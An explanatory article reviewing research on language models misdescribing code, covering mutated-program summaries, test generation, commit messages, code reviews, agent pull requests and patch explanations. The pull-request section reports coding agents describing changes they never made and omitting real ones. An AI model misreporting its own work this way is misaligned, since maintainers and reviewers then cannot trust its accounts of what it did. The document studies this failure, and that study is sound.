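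Another example suggests where such sentences come from. A function named `belowZero` goes through a list of deposits and withdrawals and returns true if the balance ever becomes negative. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, summarized it correctly. The researchers then deleted the check `if (balance < 0)` but kept the `return true` after it, so the function returned true for any list with at least one entry. Phi-2 still wrote that it returns true if the sum is below zero. The researchers also used SHAP, which estimates how much each part of an input contributed to an output. SHAP attributed the summary of the original code to the condition, and the summary of the edited code to the function's name and general words such as `boolean` and `operation`.

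### Summarize, edit, summarize again

Khatib and colleagues replaced the similarity score with a human judgment. They asked GPT-4 to explain a program in plain English, edited the program by hand, and asked again in a fresh session so the model could not see its earlier answer. They then compared the two summaries and counted the edited program, or mutant, as a success if a reader could identify the change in behavior from the summaries.

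The mutations were of three types. A statement mutation removes or changes a whole instruction. A decision mutation changes a condition that determines what the program does next. A value mutation changes the data a line uses.

The statement example comes from merge sort, a standard way to sort a list by splitting it in half, sorting each half and merging the results. A typical merging loop looks like this:

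```python
while i < len(left) and j < len(right):
    if left[i] <= right[j]:
        merged.append(left[i])
        i += 1
    else:
        merged.append(right[j])
        j += 1    # the mutation deletes this line
```

The variables `i` and `j` track how far the loop has gone in each half. Without the last line, the loop never advances in the right half, and the version shown here would keep adding the same item to the result until the computer ran out of memory. GPT-4's summary of the mutant still included the claim that the program increments the index.

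The decision example is a hash map, a table for fast lookups that slows down as it fills. Such tables usually grow when their load factor, the number of entries divided by the number of slots, passes some limit, here 0.7. The mutation replaced `self.size / self.capacity` with `self.size * self.capacity`. Once the table holds an entry, the product is at least 1, so it passes the limit no matter how full the table is. GPT-4 still described the load factor as "size divided by capacity".

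In the value example, a function originally printed each customer's name and the amount in the customer's wallet. The mutant prints the contents of the shopping cart instead, but keeps the text "Wallet: " in front of them. GPT-4 described the mutant as a function that "prints out the list of customers and their wallet balances". Khatib and colleagues think that the model based its description on the fixed text. A label, like a name, is evidence of intent and might also mislead a hurried human reader, but the variable on the same line of output showed that the function was printing the cart's contents.

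### More misses in larger programs

The main experiment used 12 programs that the researchers generated with GPT-4 and then edited. They included single functions, single classes, programs with several classes, and multithreaded programs, in which several parts run at the same time and share data. The researchers placed mutations of each type in the first, middle and last third of every program, which gave 324 mutants. Two researchers independently classified every mutant and agreed on 96.6% of them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93.

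| Program | Mutants | Edits revealed by GPT-4's summaries | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single function | 81 | 76.5% | 23.5% |
| Single class | 81 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Several classes | 81 | 28.4% | 71.6% |
| Multithreaded | 81 | 17.3% | 82.7% |
| All | 324 | 38.9% | 61.1% |

A chi-square test, which measures how far a table of counts departs from what chance would produce, gave a value of 69.04 for these four groups (p < 0.001). But the test treats the 324 mutants as independent, when they come from only three programs per group. If one of the three multithreaded programs were unusually hard to summarize, the summaries of all 27 of its mutants would be worse. The gap between single functions and the other three groups is large enough to take seriously, but the order of those three is much less certain.

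It is also unclear why the larger programs were harder. Khatib and colleagues suggest that the model has to follow relationships across functions, classes and threads. Length is another possible explanation, since the programs had a median of 60 lines where the summary revealed the edit and 116 lines where it did not. Suppose a model mentions about 20 details in any summary, whatever the program's size. A randomly chosen edit would then have a one in two chance of affecting a mentioned detail in a program with 40 details, but only a one in six chance in a program with 120. The miss rate would rise steeply with program size even if the model interpreted every line correctly. Separate counts of the summaries that left out the edited logic and those that got it wrong would have helped to decide between these explanations, but the paper gives only the total.

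#### Where the edit was and what type it was

The location of the edit made no detectable difference (p = 0.890). The researchers had wondered whether GPT-4 would overlook the middle of a program, because people remember the beginning and end of a list best and earlier work had found a similar pattern in language models reading long texts. The programs in this study were shorter than those texts. If the mutants were spread evenly across the three locations, it follows from the published statistic that the success rates were within three percentage points of one another.

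Mutation type had no significant effect overall either (p = 0.378), but there were large differences within some kinds of program. In the programs with several classes, GPT-4's summaries revealed 48% of the value mutations, compared with 22% of the decision mutations and 15% of the statement mutations. Value mutations had a similar lead in single-class programs but lost it in multithreaded ones. The paper reports only that performance on value mutations degraded sharply there, but its other percentages and its test statistic imply that GPT-4 revealed at most one of 27, again assuming equal groups.

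Khatib and colleagues suggest that values are hard to follow when several threads can change them at different times. That is plausible, but with only three programs, the result may also be due to which values they chose to edit. Either way, the effects of mutation type seem to run in different directions in different programs and cancel out in the total, so "no significant effect of mutation type" is not evidence that type doesn't matter.

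### Leaving the edit out and describing the original program

Khatib and colleagues read through the misses and found that the summaries had failed in two ways. Some were too abstract, giving the program's general purpose without mentioning the logic that the edit had changed, so the same text fitted both versions. Others mentioned that logic but described it as it was in the original program, as in the merge sort, hash map and wallet examples.

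Two summaries can both miss a change in the code but cause different problems for a reader. Suppose a researcher removes the line of `load_config` that deletes the backup. A description based only on the function's name would stay the same, which is a miss, but it would contain no false statement about either version. A summary of the changed code that still mentioned the deletion would also be a miss, and it would be false.

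Because the miss rate adds these cases together, it would be wrong to report the overall figure of 61.1% as the rate at which GPT-4 writes false statements about code. That rate could be higher, since a summary may reveal the edit but contain a false statement about another line, which the method would not record. The miss rate does set an upper limit on the share of summaries that misdescribe the edited logic by repeating the original behavior, because every such summary is a miss.

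Some of the misses are also hard to blame on the model, because the prompt asked for an explanation in plain English without saying how detailed it should be. A colleague given the same request might reasonably say that a program sorts a list with merge sort. But such an abstract summary is harmless only if the edit preserves the program's general purpose. If one missing line stops the program from sorting, the summary is false.

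Summaries that describe the original program are harder to excuse, because they include the detail and get it wrong. Khatib and colleagues attribute them to GPT-4 recognizing a familiar algorithm and reporting its usual steps. They saw the same thing with edits to operations on heaps (structures that give quick access to the smallest or largest item) and to Kruskal's algorithm, which finds the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points of a network. Assuming the usual steps normally gives the right answer for a familiar algorithm, so small changes to one are the easiest to miss.

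### GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 on the same edits

GPT-4 had written much of the code in the main experiment, which might have made that code easier for GPT-4 to summarize. Khatib and colleagues therefore also tested human-written code. They picked 50 programs at random from Less Basic Python Problems, a set of 161 exercises. Its creators wrote the exercises from scratch or took them from non-public sources, so that models were less likely to have seen them in training. Khatib and colleagues made one mutation of each type in every program. Two models, a GPT-4 version from November 2023 and GPT-5.2, each summarized all 150 mutants with the same prompt.

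| Mutation type | Mutants | GPT-4 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | 50 | 46% | 76% |
| Decision | 50 | 44% | 88% |
| Value | 50 | 58% | 92% |
| All | 150 | 49.3% | 85.3% |

On the same 150 mutants, GPT-5.2's summaries revealed 128 of the edits and GPT-4's revealed 74. This difference is far too large to be chance, so the GPT-4 results are out of date as a description of current language models.

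The paper describes this as 14 months of progress because it mistakenly dates GPT-5.2 to January 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025) is dated December 11, 2025, so about 25 months separate the two models, nearly twice as long as the paper reports.

The paper also notes that GPT-4 did better on the human-written programs (49.3%) than on its own (38.9%), and attributes this to the human-written programs being simpler, since most are single functions. But GPT-4 did much better on the single functions in the main experiment (76.5%). The human-written exercises may be harder, or GPT-4 may have had an advantage on code it had helped to write. Either way, 76.5% looks too optimistic for functions written by people.

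#### What GPT-5.2 still missed

GPT-5.2 missed the edit in 22 of 150 mutants, or 14.7%. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 10% to 21%, and the actual uncertainty is somewhat larger because the mutants come in groups of three from the same program.

Twelve of the 22 misses were statement mutations, six were decision mutations and four were value mutations. Khatib and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 handles wrong constants better than changes to control flow, the order in which a program carries out its instructions. The figures only loosely support this, because decision mutations alter control flow most directly and GPT-5.2 revealed 88% of those. Perhaps deleted instructions are harder, because the model has to detect that a line is missing instead of reading a changed number or condition. However, the differences between the three types could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.06).

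In more than 48% of GPT-5.2's successes, the summary described the edit as a mistake, using words such as "bug", "incorrect" or "will crash". This is more useful to a code reviewer than a neutral description, because the reviewer learns both what the program does and that its author probably meant something else.

But the test may not have measured how well the models understood the changed code. The exercises follow well-known algorithms, and a mutation often breaks the algorithm in an obvious way. A model that reports any difference from the standard version will do well, even if it hasn't worked out what the program now does. Khatib and colleagues suspect something like this, because both models often detected an edit without properly explaining its effect. Much unusual code has no standard version to compare it with. For example, a settings loader that deletes a backup doesn't break a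 textbook pattern, and it runs without an error. It's unclear whether a model that is good at spotting broken merge sorts would be equally good at mentioning the deletion.

#### How far the comparison can be trusted

The simplicity of the code matters most. GPT-4's success rate fell from 76.5% on single functions to 33.3% on single classes, and nobody has published the corresponding figures for GPT-5.2. Khatib and colleagues call the result on the exercises a best case. They expect GPT-5.2's rate to decline on larger programs too, though probably not to GPT-4's level.

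Only one person classified the summaries in this part of the study. The researchers argue that any bias would have affected both models equally, but a lenient or strict reader could have affected them differently. A summary that calls a line a bug makes the edit hard to overlook, while an equally accurate description that doesn't call it a bug leaves more to the reader's judgment. This probably doesn't explain a gap of 36 percentage points, and the high agreement in the main experiment suggests that most cases were clear, but it could have changed the 85.3% figure by a few points.

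The study also used a single prompt, so its results describe what a programmer gets from a casual question, which is probably the most common way of asking. A request to list every condition and every change to a variable would presumably have produced longer summaries with fewer omissions, but it would also have given the model more chances to write something false.

On the other hand, the comparison may understate what GPT-5.2 can do. According to OpenAI's guide for programmers, *Using GPT-5.2*, the model does no extended reasoning before it answers unless the user asks for it. Khatib and colleagues don't report which reasoning setting they used, but they set the temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice, to 0. According to a table that users compiled in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, on OpenAI's developer forum, GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature setting when reasoning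 is off, while reasoning models generally don't. So the 85.3% probably comes from GPT-5.2 answering without extended reasoning. Lam and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning made models more robust to altered code when they predicted its output. It may also reduce the misses in summaries, but this remains to be tested.

The mutations do not resemble typical programming mistakes, since the researchers wanted edits that were certain to change the code's behavior. The miss rate therefore does not estimate the share of real bugs that a summary would fail to reveal. Some real bugs are more conspicuous than a deleted `j += 1`, and others depend on a rare combination of inputs that no short summary would mention.

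### Newer models writing tests for edited programs

No replication with other 2026 models seems to have appeared. Khatib and colleagues tried Gemini 2.5 Flash on one sample from each of their four groups of programs and saw the same kinds of failure, but four samples show only that the failures are not confined to OpenAI's models.

The closest later work has models write tests instead of summaries. Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, used eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. To write a passing test, a model has to work out what the code does, so the test's expected output is a small, precise description of the code's behavior.

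The programs were short, self-contained solutions in Java and Python from Project CodeNet, a large public collection. For each model, the researchers kept only the programs for which that model had written tests that all passed. They then edited each program, gave the new version to a fresh session of the same model, and told it to write tests that pass on the code provided. Some edits changed the program's behavior, for example by swapping a plus for a minus. Others left it unchanged, for example by adding an `else` branch that does nothing.

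One of the programs reads a number *n* and then *n* strings, and prints how many different strings it read. The edit changed `range(n)` to `range(n - 1)`, so that the program ignores the last string. GPT-5.2 wrote a test with ten different strings and stated that the output should be 10, but the edited program prints 9.

Across all the edits that changed behavior, the models wrote 119,163 tests, of which 23,977 failed. The researchers ran the failed tests on the original programs, which the models had not seen in that session. Over 99% of them passed, and they ran the part of the code that the edit had changed. If the models had only made arithmetic mistakes or written broken tests, many of the tests would have failed on both versions. Instead, the models described the original program, as GPT-4's summaries had described an unbroken merge sort.

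Haroon and colleagues think this happens mainly because the models learned the public programs, or ones like them, during training and reproduced their behavior from memory. Their experiment can't distinguish memory from a reasonable guess. Someone who had never seen the string-counting program could infer from the rest of the code that it was supposed to count all *n* strings, and could overlook the `- 1`. GPT-4 also described the intended algorithm in its summaries of the Less Basic Python Problems, which it was unlikely to have seen. This suggests that memory of a particular program isn't necessary, and that familiarity with the general type of algorithm may be enough.

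The drop in pass rates is harder to interpret than the 99%. The average fell from 100% on the original programs to 66.5% after edits that changed behavior, and to 78.9% after harmless ones. The original programs scored 100% because they were selected for it. Gemini 2.5 Flash tried 2,155 Python programs to get 100 with perfect tests, and some of those successes must have been luck. If it had tried the same unchanged programs again, it would probably have failed on some. The paper gives no figure for a second attempt, so the result after harmless edits is the better baseline. Measured from that baseline, changing the behavior lowered the average by about 12 percentage points, rather than 33.5.

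GPT-5.2 did worse than most, passing 56.2% of its tests after edits that changed behavior, while GPT-5 Mini, a smaller and older model, passed 82.9%. Haroon and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2 had memorized more. A lack of reasoning might also explain the result, since GPT-5.2 would have answered without any if they left it on its default setting.

The 56.2% is compatible with the 85.3% of edits that the same model's summaries revealed, because tests are graded more strictly. A test has to give the exact output for a particular input, so one mistake makes it fail, while a summary gets credit if a reader can tell what changed, even if the wording is loose. GPT-5.2 could have written in a summary that the string-counting program skips the last entry and still have put 10 in a test. Nobody has yet asked a model for both a summary and tests of the same mutants, which would show how often its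 summary reveals an edit but its tests give the wrong output.

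## False statements in commit messages, code reviews and pull requests

In the mutation experiments, the models were given only the program before or after an edit. Programmers often need a description of the edit itself. When they save a set of changes to a project (a commit), they attach a short commit message describing what they changed and why. To ask a project's maintainers to accept one or more commits, they open a pull request, which has a longer description. Other programmers then write code review comments on anything that looks wrong. Language models now write all of these texts.

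The model usually works from a diff, which marks removed lines with a minus sign and added lines with a plus sign, and includes a few unchanged lines around them. This diff removes one of the side effects of `load_config`:

```diff
     with open(path) as f:
         settings = json.load(f)
-    with open(path, "w") as f:
-        json.dump(DEFAULTS, f)
     if os.path.exists(path + ".bak"):
```

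The message "Stop overwriting the settings file when loading it" is true, but the similar message "Keep the user's settings between runs" would be false if another function still reset the file. The diff also ends before the line that deletes the backup, so a model given only the diff can't detect the deletion. *Capturing the Context-Aware Code Change via Dynamic Control Flow Graph* points out that the meaning of changed code depends heavily on the unchanged code around it.

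The reason for a change is often missing from the diff, so a model has to leave it out or guess it. In an example from *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation* (Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam, 2025), a model correctly wrote that a commit added `scheme` to a search path. The programmer's message also explained that this was to handle zip archives.

### Hand-checking 1,596 messages and comments

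Liu and colleagues used commits from CommitBench, which pairs diffs from more than 72,000 repositories with the programmers' messages, and reviews from CodeReviewer, which pairs diffs from over 1,000 projects with human comments. They trained three models on each task: Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion, and CCT5, a much smaller model designed for code changes. The trained models had higher BLEU scores than models of up to 72 billion parameters not trained for the task. BLEU was again a poor guide to truthfulness, since CCT5 had the best score on reviews and also the most hallucinations.

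Two of the researchers labelled the three models' output for 264 review diffs and 268 commit diffs. They first checked whether each text meant the same as the human one and, if it didn't, whether it conflicted with the code, the task or itself. They gave a text with several sentences the label of its worst sentence, and labelled a claim "unsure" if checking it required knowledge of the project.

| Task and model | Conflicts with the code | All hallucinations | Unsure |
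|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, CCT5 | 26.5% | 47.0% | 22.0% |
| Reviews, Llama 3.1 | 23.9% | 46.2% | 41.3% |
| Reviews, Qwen2.5 | 24.6% | 42.8% | 43.2% |
| Commit messages, CCT5 | 17.2% | 19.5% | 5.6% |
| Commit messages, Llama 3.1 | 19.8% | 21.6% | 16.4% |
| Commit messages, Qwen2.5 | 13.1% | 14.2% | 15.3% |

The averages are 45% for reviews and 18% for commit messages, which the paper's abstract rounds up to 50% and 20%. Liu and colleagues divide the errors into four main types, with these examples from code reviews:

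- Input inconsistency, where the text conflicts with the code. One comment recommended using `Trim()`, which removes surrounding spaces, although the new code already used it.
- Logic inconsistency, where the text contradicts itself. One comment suggested testing that a value was a `dict` and not a `dict`.
- Input repetition, where the model copies its input. One "review" merely repeated a programmer's remark from the code, that a component "cannot load conditionally".
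- Intent deviation, where the text does a different job from the one requested. A model that should have reviewed a change wrote that it was a bug fix, because the old code had used `period.fraction` instead of `period.nanosec`.

The comment about `period.nanosec` is useless as a review, but it describes the change correctly. Intent deviation occurs in 16% to 17% of the reviews by Llama and Qwen and in almost none of the commit messages, so much of the gap between the two tasks does not come from false statements. When only conflicts with the code are counted, the average rates are 25% for reviews and 17% for commit messages.

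Liu and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap exists because reviewing is harder. A commit message can restate what the diff shows, whereas a reviewer has to find a problem that the diff may not show directly. A commit message can also be too vague to be wrong. The annotators labelled 16% of CCT5's commit messages uninformative and didn't count them as hallucinations. The uninformative category includes texts like "Minor refactoring in VRaptor".

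#### How reliable the labels are

The "unsure" labels make the rate of false reviews highly uncertain. If every unsure review by Llama were false, its rate would be 88% instead of 46%. Some of these comments claimed, for example, that `False` was the default value of a setting that the diff didn't define. Better access to the project would have settled some of these cases.

The annotators also found the task difficult. In the second of two pilot rounds, their Cohen's kappa was 0.56 for reviews and 0.38 for commit messages. Kappa rose above 0.95 after they discussed their disagreements, so the higher figure does not measure independent agreement.

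One of the paper's examples of a false commit message seems to be mislabelled. A program called Nomad had always read a recovery file in one format. The change kept that format for protocol versions below 3 and added a different one for version 3 and above. The model CCT5 wrote the message "nomad: fix peers.json recovery for protocol version 3". Liu and colleagues call this a misrepresentation because the diff adds a test for versions below 3. But nothing changed for those versions, and the programmer's own message also said that the commit added support for version 3. The model's message looks correct once you work out what the old code did, and having to do that makes diffs hard to label.

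#### Reviews by newer models

All three models were small, and the two larger ones date from 2024. In *HalluJudge*, Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues (2026) checked 143 review comments that Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3-Coder and GPT-5 had written about private code at the software company Atlassian. They counted a comment as hallucinated if even one of its claims was unsupported by the diff, and found 32, or 22%. Allowing for sampling error alone, the rate could be roughly 16% to 30%.

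In one illustrative example, a change only made a program fetch a user's details without waiting for the result. The model's comment warned of SQL injection, an attack that inserts malicious commands into a database query, but the diff contained no query.

The older study's 45% error rate and the newer study's 22% aren't directly comparable. The older figure includes reviews that were off-task but not false, while the newer one includes unsupported claims that Liu and colleagues might have labelled "unsure". The studies also used different code and instructions. Newer models probably do better, but these two studies can't show by how much.

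### Confidence and attribution as signs of error

Liu and colleagues also tested 26 measures that might detect hallucinations automatically. Two, including BLEU, compare the generated text with one written by a person, which doesn't exist when a programmer needs a new message. The other 24 need only the diff, the generated text and a model.

Some of these metrics measure a model's confidence, using its next-word probabilities or the raw scores behind them. A model that is making something up might spread the probability over many words instead of concentrating it on one. The researchers averaged these measurements over the whole text.

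Others measure attribution, which estimates how much each piece of the input contributed to each word of the output. A model represents a piece of input as a list of numbers. The method calculates how much the score of an output word would change if those numbers changed slightly, and multiplies the result by the numbers themselves:

attribution of input *i* to output word *t* = xᵢ × ∂yₜ/∂xᵢ

For each output word, the researchers took the largest attribution from any piece of the input, then averaged these values over the text. They did this separately for the changed and unchanged lines. A description of a change should depend mainly on the changed lines, so a low value for those lines is a warning sign.

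In one example, a programmer added a third argument, `false`, to a call that already passed `tlsClientConfig` to a function named `dial`. Qwen's review recommended passing `tlsClientConfig` to `dial`. The two highest attribution scores, 0.137 and 0.118, were for code that the change left untouched, while the new argument scored only 0.009. The confidence scores for `tlsClientConfig` and `dial` were high, so confidence alone would not have revealed the error.

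The table shows the ROC-AUC for telling hallucinated texts from sound ones, where 0.5 is guessing.

| Measures | Code reviews | Commit messages |
|---|---|---|
| Best single measure, as reported | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Comparisons with a human text, combined | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Measures that need no human text, combined | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| All measures combined | 0.69 | 0.75 |

The single measures are close to useless. BLEU is slightly better than the table suggests, because a low score indicates an error, and reading it that way gives 0.65 for commit messages. Combining measures helps because they flag different texts, and leaving out the human text lowers the results only slightly. But the researchers fitted the combinations to the same labelled texts and mention no separate test set, so the results on new texts may be worse. The paper also reports accuracies of 76% to 83%, but always choosing the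 more common label would have come within three percentage points of each.

Contrary to expectation, texts to which Llama gave higher raw scores were more likely to be hallucinated. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model is overconfident. A programmer therefore can't take a model's high confidence as evidence that its text is correct.

Asking a strong model to compare the text with the diff seems to work better. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues report a precision, recall and F1 of 0.85 for Gemini 3 on the Atlassian comments. Some of their other results are consistent with these scores only if the scores are averages over hallucinated and sound comments, in which case Gemini found perhaps three-quarters of the hallucinated ones.

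Models that check commit messages against the code raise many false alarms. *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested six open models on this task. On average, they caught 86% of the mismatched messages but also flagged 36% of the correct ones. If 18% of messages were wrong, roughly the share in the study by Liu and colleagues, only one flag in three would be right.

### Pull requests written by coding agents

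Coding agents write the code as well as the description, and publish both in real projects. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests by five agents. They couldn't read them all, so they scored each description on three signs of a mismatch:

score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

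The scope measure checks whether the description's length suits the amount of code changed. The file types measure checks whether the agent changed the kinds of file it mentions, such as tests. The task type measure checks whether the wording suits the kind of task, such as a bug fix. The researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand and set the threshold for a severe mismatch at 0.61, the value at which the score agreed best with their labels.

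By this measure, 406 pull requests (1.7%) had a severe mismatch. The rate was 8.7% for GitHub Copilot, which accounted for 234 of the 406, and 0.4% for Devin.

Gong and colleagues classified the mismatches in 432 pull requests that they had judged partly or wholly misaligned. In 45.4% of these requests, the description claimed changes that the agent had not made, which the researchers call phantom changes. Another 22.0% of the descriptions left out significant changes, and 18.8% contained only placeholder or generic text.

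Phantom changes made up 74% of Copilot's cases. Some may have been plans for work that the agent never finished. That is a different failure from falsely describing finished work, though the description is wrong either way. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to watch for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it".

#### Acceptance of mismatched requests

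Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with a severe mismatch and 80.0% of the others. Most of that gap comes from Copilot, because maintainers accepted only eight of its 234 mismatched requests. Without Copilot, the figures are about 62% and 82%, so the gap shrinks from 52 percentage points to 20. OpenAI's Codex also shows a clear difference, 62.5% against 87.2%. The other three agents had too few mismatched requests to tell whether their acceptance rates differed.

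Pooling data from different agents can create a misleading pattern. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that rejected performance fixes had much longer descriptions than accepted ones, with medians of 271 and 97 words. This gap arose because the agents differ in style and acceptance rate, and length made no difference within Copilot, Codex or Devin. The mismatch result is more robust, since it holds within Codex and in a regression that controls for the agent. But it doesn't show that maintainers noticed the false descriptions. An agent that does a job badly may also describe it badly, and maintainers may have rejected the pull requests because of the code.

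### Why 1.7% and 18% can both be right

Severe mismatches in pull requests are about a tenth as common as hallucinations in the commit messages that Liu and colleagues checked. Part of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. Liu and colleagues counted a commit message as a hallucination if it contained even one false sentence. Gong and colleagues treated partly misaligned descriptions as aligned when they calculated the 1.7%, so a single false statement in a long description would probably not count.

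Their score also can't detect most false statements. Suppose an agent changes a time limit from 30 seconds to 60 and writes that it reduced the limit. The description has a suitable length, mentions the right files and sounds like a bug fix, so it gets a good score.

The score missed even some severe mismatches. In the hand-labelled sample, it had a precision of 0.742 and a recall of 0.548, which is consistent with it flagging 23 of 42 misaligned pull requests. The 19 it missed were about 3.3% of the requests it did not flag. If it missed the same share across all 23,247, the true rate of severe mismatch would be nearer 5% than 1.7%. This estimate is rough because the researchers chose the sample to cover every agent, task and range of scores, not to represent the whole collection.

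The models in the laboratory were also small and saw only a diff, whereas a coding agent has usually received a task, read parts of the project and made the change itself, so it has better evidence of what changed and why. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions were generally close in meaning to their diffs. In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, Pham and Ghaleb (2026) found that agents' commit messages scored slightly higher than human ones on similarity (0.72 against 0.68), though their summaries of whole pull requests scored slightly lower (0.86 against 0.88).

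Similarity scores can miss a wrong detail, and they can also produce too many false positives. When Gong and colleagues tried one as an alternative detector, it flagged 60% of pull requests, and only 8% of its flags in the hand-labelled sample were correct. Nobody seems to have checked a large sample of agents' pull requests sentence by sentence, so the share with at least one false statement is unknown. Even a careful reader of the diff would miss some false statements. In *Below the Stopwatch* (2026), tests showed that one agent's change made a program faster, but not for the reason the agent gave.

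## Coding agents explaining their own patches

Running the program can settle some of an agent's claims about its own work, especially the claim that it fixed a bug. A coding agent submits its repair as a patch (a set of edits meant to fix the bug), usually with a few paragraphs on what was wrong and what it changed. In *ExplainBench*, Pan, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a reader can learn from those paragraphs. They argue that developers increasingly rely on the explanation instead of reading the patch because agents now make changes of tens or hundreds of lines.

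In their method, a second model reads the agent's explanation, but not the patch, and answers multiple-choice questions about the bug and the repair. The researchers know the correct answers because they have run the code. Nobody has to judge whether each sentence in the explanation is true, and omitting a fact that a question depends on lowers the score as much as misstating it.

### Four questions about each bug

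Two of the questions concern intent, meaning what the program should do once the bug is fixed. Pan and colleagues take this from the patch the project's developers wrote. The other two concern effect, meaning what the agent's patch actually changes. Each pair has one question about the whole program and one about a single function.

One of the bugs is in code that builds tables of data. The test for it puts an array into a table, takes out the resulting column and checks what type it has:

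```python
table = Table([array], names=["col1"])
col = table["col1"]
assert isinstance(col, Column)
```

The `assert` line makes the test fail unless the condition after it is true. The developers wanted an ordinary `Column`, and the buggy program produced something else. The four questions about this bug are:

| Question | What the reader model sees besides the explanation | What it has to choose |
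|---|---|---|
| Intent, whole program | The test, with the condition after `assert` hidden | The hidden condition |
| Effect, whole program | The complete test | The result of the test before the patch, and the result after it |
| Intent, single function | The function `_convert_data_to_col`, its inputs and one of its lines | The expression that best describes the change the developers intended |
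| Effect, single function | The same kind of information, without the patch | The expression whose value the agent's patch changes, or "no effect" |

The wrong options for the hidden condition include that the column is not a `Column` and that it has an attribute called `mask`. Every question also offers the option "Explanation insufficient to answer", which earns no credit but lets the researchers separate explanations that left something out from explanations that misled the reader. The question about the test result needs two answers, and both must be right.

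Let B be the set of bugs and D the four types of question, and let a(b, d) be 1 if the reader answers question d about bug b correctly and 0 if not. Then:

score = (1 / |D|) × Σ over d of [ (1 / |B|) × Σ over b of a(b, d) ]

Every bug has all four questions, so the score is the share of questions answered correctly. An agent whose explanations earned 80%, 60%, 50% and 30% on the four types would score 0.55. Subtracting the score from 1 gives roughly the miss rate for four chosen facts per bug, so an explanation could get full marks and still contain a false sentence about a fifth fact.

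### Where the correct answers come from

The bugs come from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 real problem reports from open-source projects, each with the developers' fix and tests. Pan and colleagues kept 297, dropping bugs for which the developers' patch failed the tests and programs whose runs were too long or unstable to record in detail. The remaining bugs did not differ significantly from the full set in project, difficulty or patch size.

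The tests are property-based, meaning they try many inputs of a certain kind and check that the output always has some property. SWE-bench Verified has no such tests for these bugs, so the researchers had a GPT-5.2 agent write them after showing it the developers' patch and existing test. They accepted a test only if it failed on the buggy program and passed on the developers' repaired version, and they wrote the last 2% of the tests by hand. A model also supplied the wrong options for the hidden condition. To avoid including a second correct answer, the researchers ran the test with each option in place and kept the option only if the test then passed on the buggy program or failed on the repaired one.

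The questions about single functions took more machinery. Software recorded each line that the program executed and the values of its variables, with and without the patch, and found the first point where the two runs differed. A model then proposed ten expressions whose values should differ at that point and ten whose values should not. A debugger evaluated all of them in both versions, and the researchers threw out the ones the model had put in the wrong group. As the correct answer, the software picked the expression spelled most like the unchanged ones, so that the reader couldn't recognize it by its looks. It then chose the wrong options one at a time, giving each candidate this score:

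0.7 × similarity to the correct answer − 0.3 × similarity to the closest option already chosen

The first term favors options that are easy to confuse with the correct answer. The second keeps them from being near copies of one another.

To check the questions, Pan and colleagues gave the reader blank explanations. It scored 0 because it always chose "Explanation insufficient to answer". So the reader does not answer from the test or the function alone when it has no explanation, but it might when it has a poor one. A single vague sentence could be enough to make a model guess, and the surrounding code would then help it guess correctly. A harder control would have been an explanation such as "The bug is fixed", or one written for a different bug, but the paper reports neither.

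### The best bug fixer ranked fourth at explaining

The researchers chose five agents from the top 20 entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard in February 2026. They required each agent to be popular or have a published description, to have a full public working record, and to have written some explanation in its last step for at least 90% of the bugs. The reader was GPT-5-mini, which answered every question five times.

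OpenHands had the highest explanation score, followed by refact, Lingxi, trae-agent and mini-SWE-agent. But trae-agent fixed the most bugs, and OpenHands fixed the fourth most.

In their introduction, Pan and colleagues call the quality of explanations "independent" of skill at fixing bugs. Five agents are too few to establish that, because chance could easily produce this order even if the two were moderately related. The evidence supports only their more cautious statement that the two do not always correspond.

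The ranking for bug fixing is also uncertain. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared neighbouring entries among the top thirty on the same leaderboard, using McNemar's test, which considers only the bugs that one agent fixed and the other did not. None of the 29 differences was statistically significant, and the two leading entries had each fixed 396 of the 500 bugs. Some of trae-agent's lead may therefore be luck. But this weakens only the contrast between a "best" fixer and a worse one. If several agents fix about the same number of bugs but their explanations differ in quality, something other than skill at fixing must account for the difference.

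The explanation scores are less precise than their standard error of below 0.01 implies, because that figure apparently reflects only how much the reader's answers varied when it repeated the same questions. A different sample of 297 bugs would also have changed the scores. For a score near 0.5, this adds an uncertainty of about ±0.03 if the four answers about each bug are independent, and almost ±0.06 if they are perfectly correlated. Comparisons between agents are somewhat more precise, because all five worked on the same bugs.

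An agent that always reports success describes the result correctly whenever its patch works, so fixing more bugs should raise its explanation score. This makes trae-agent's low rank more notable, since it came fourth despite having this advantage.

#### Whether anyone asked for an explanation

The most likely reason for the ranking is that the agents' instructions and tools differ in whether they call for an explanation. OpenHands must submit its work with a tool called `finish`, whose instructions call for a message with "a clear summary of actions taken and their results". The design of trae-agent is broadly similar, but its `finish` tool has no place for a message, and its explanations are short or missing. The instructions for refact call for a bullet-point summary that includes the suspected cause of the bug. The instructions for mini-SWE-agent, which came last, don't mention explanations.

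The ranking partly measures whether an agent's designers asked for an explanation. For mini-SWE-agent, the researchers graded whatever text accompanied its final step. An extra line in its instructions might have moved it up several places. Pan and colleagues recommend changes of this kind but did not test them, and the agents differ in other ways too. Their results can help someone choose between these products, but they don't show that a model good at repairing code is bad at describing the repair.

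### What readers concluded about failed patches

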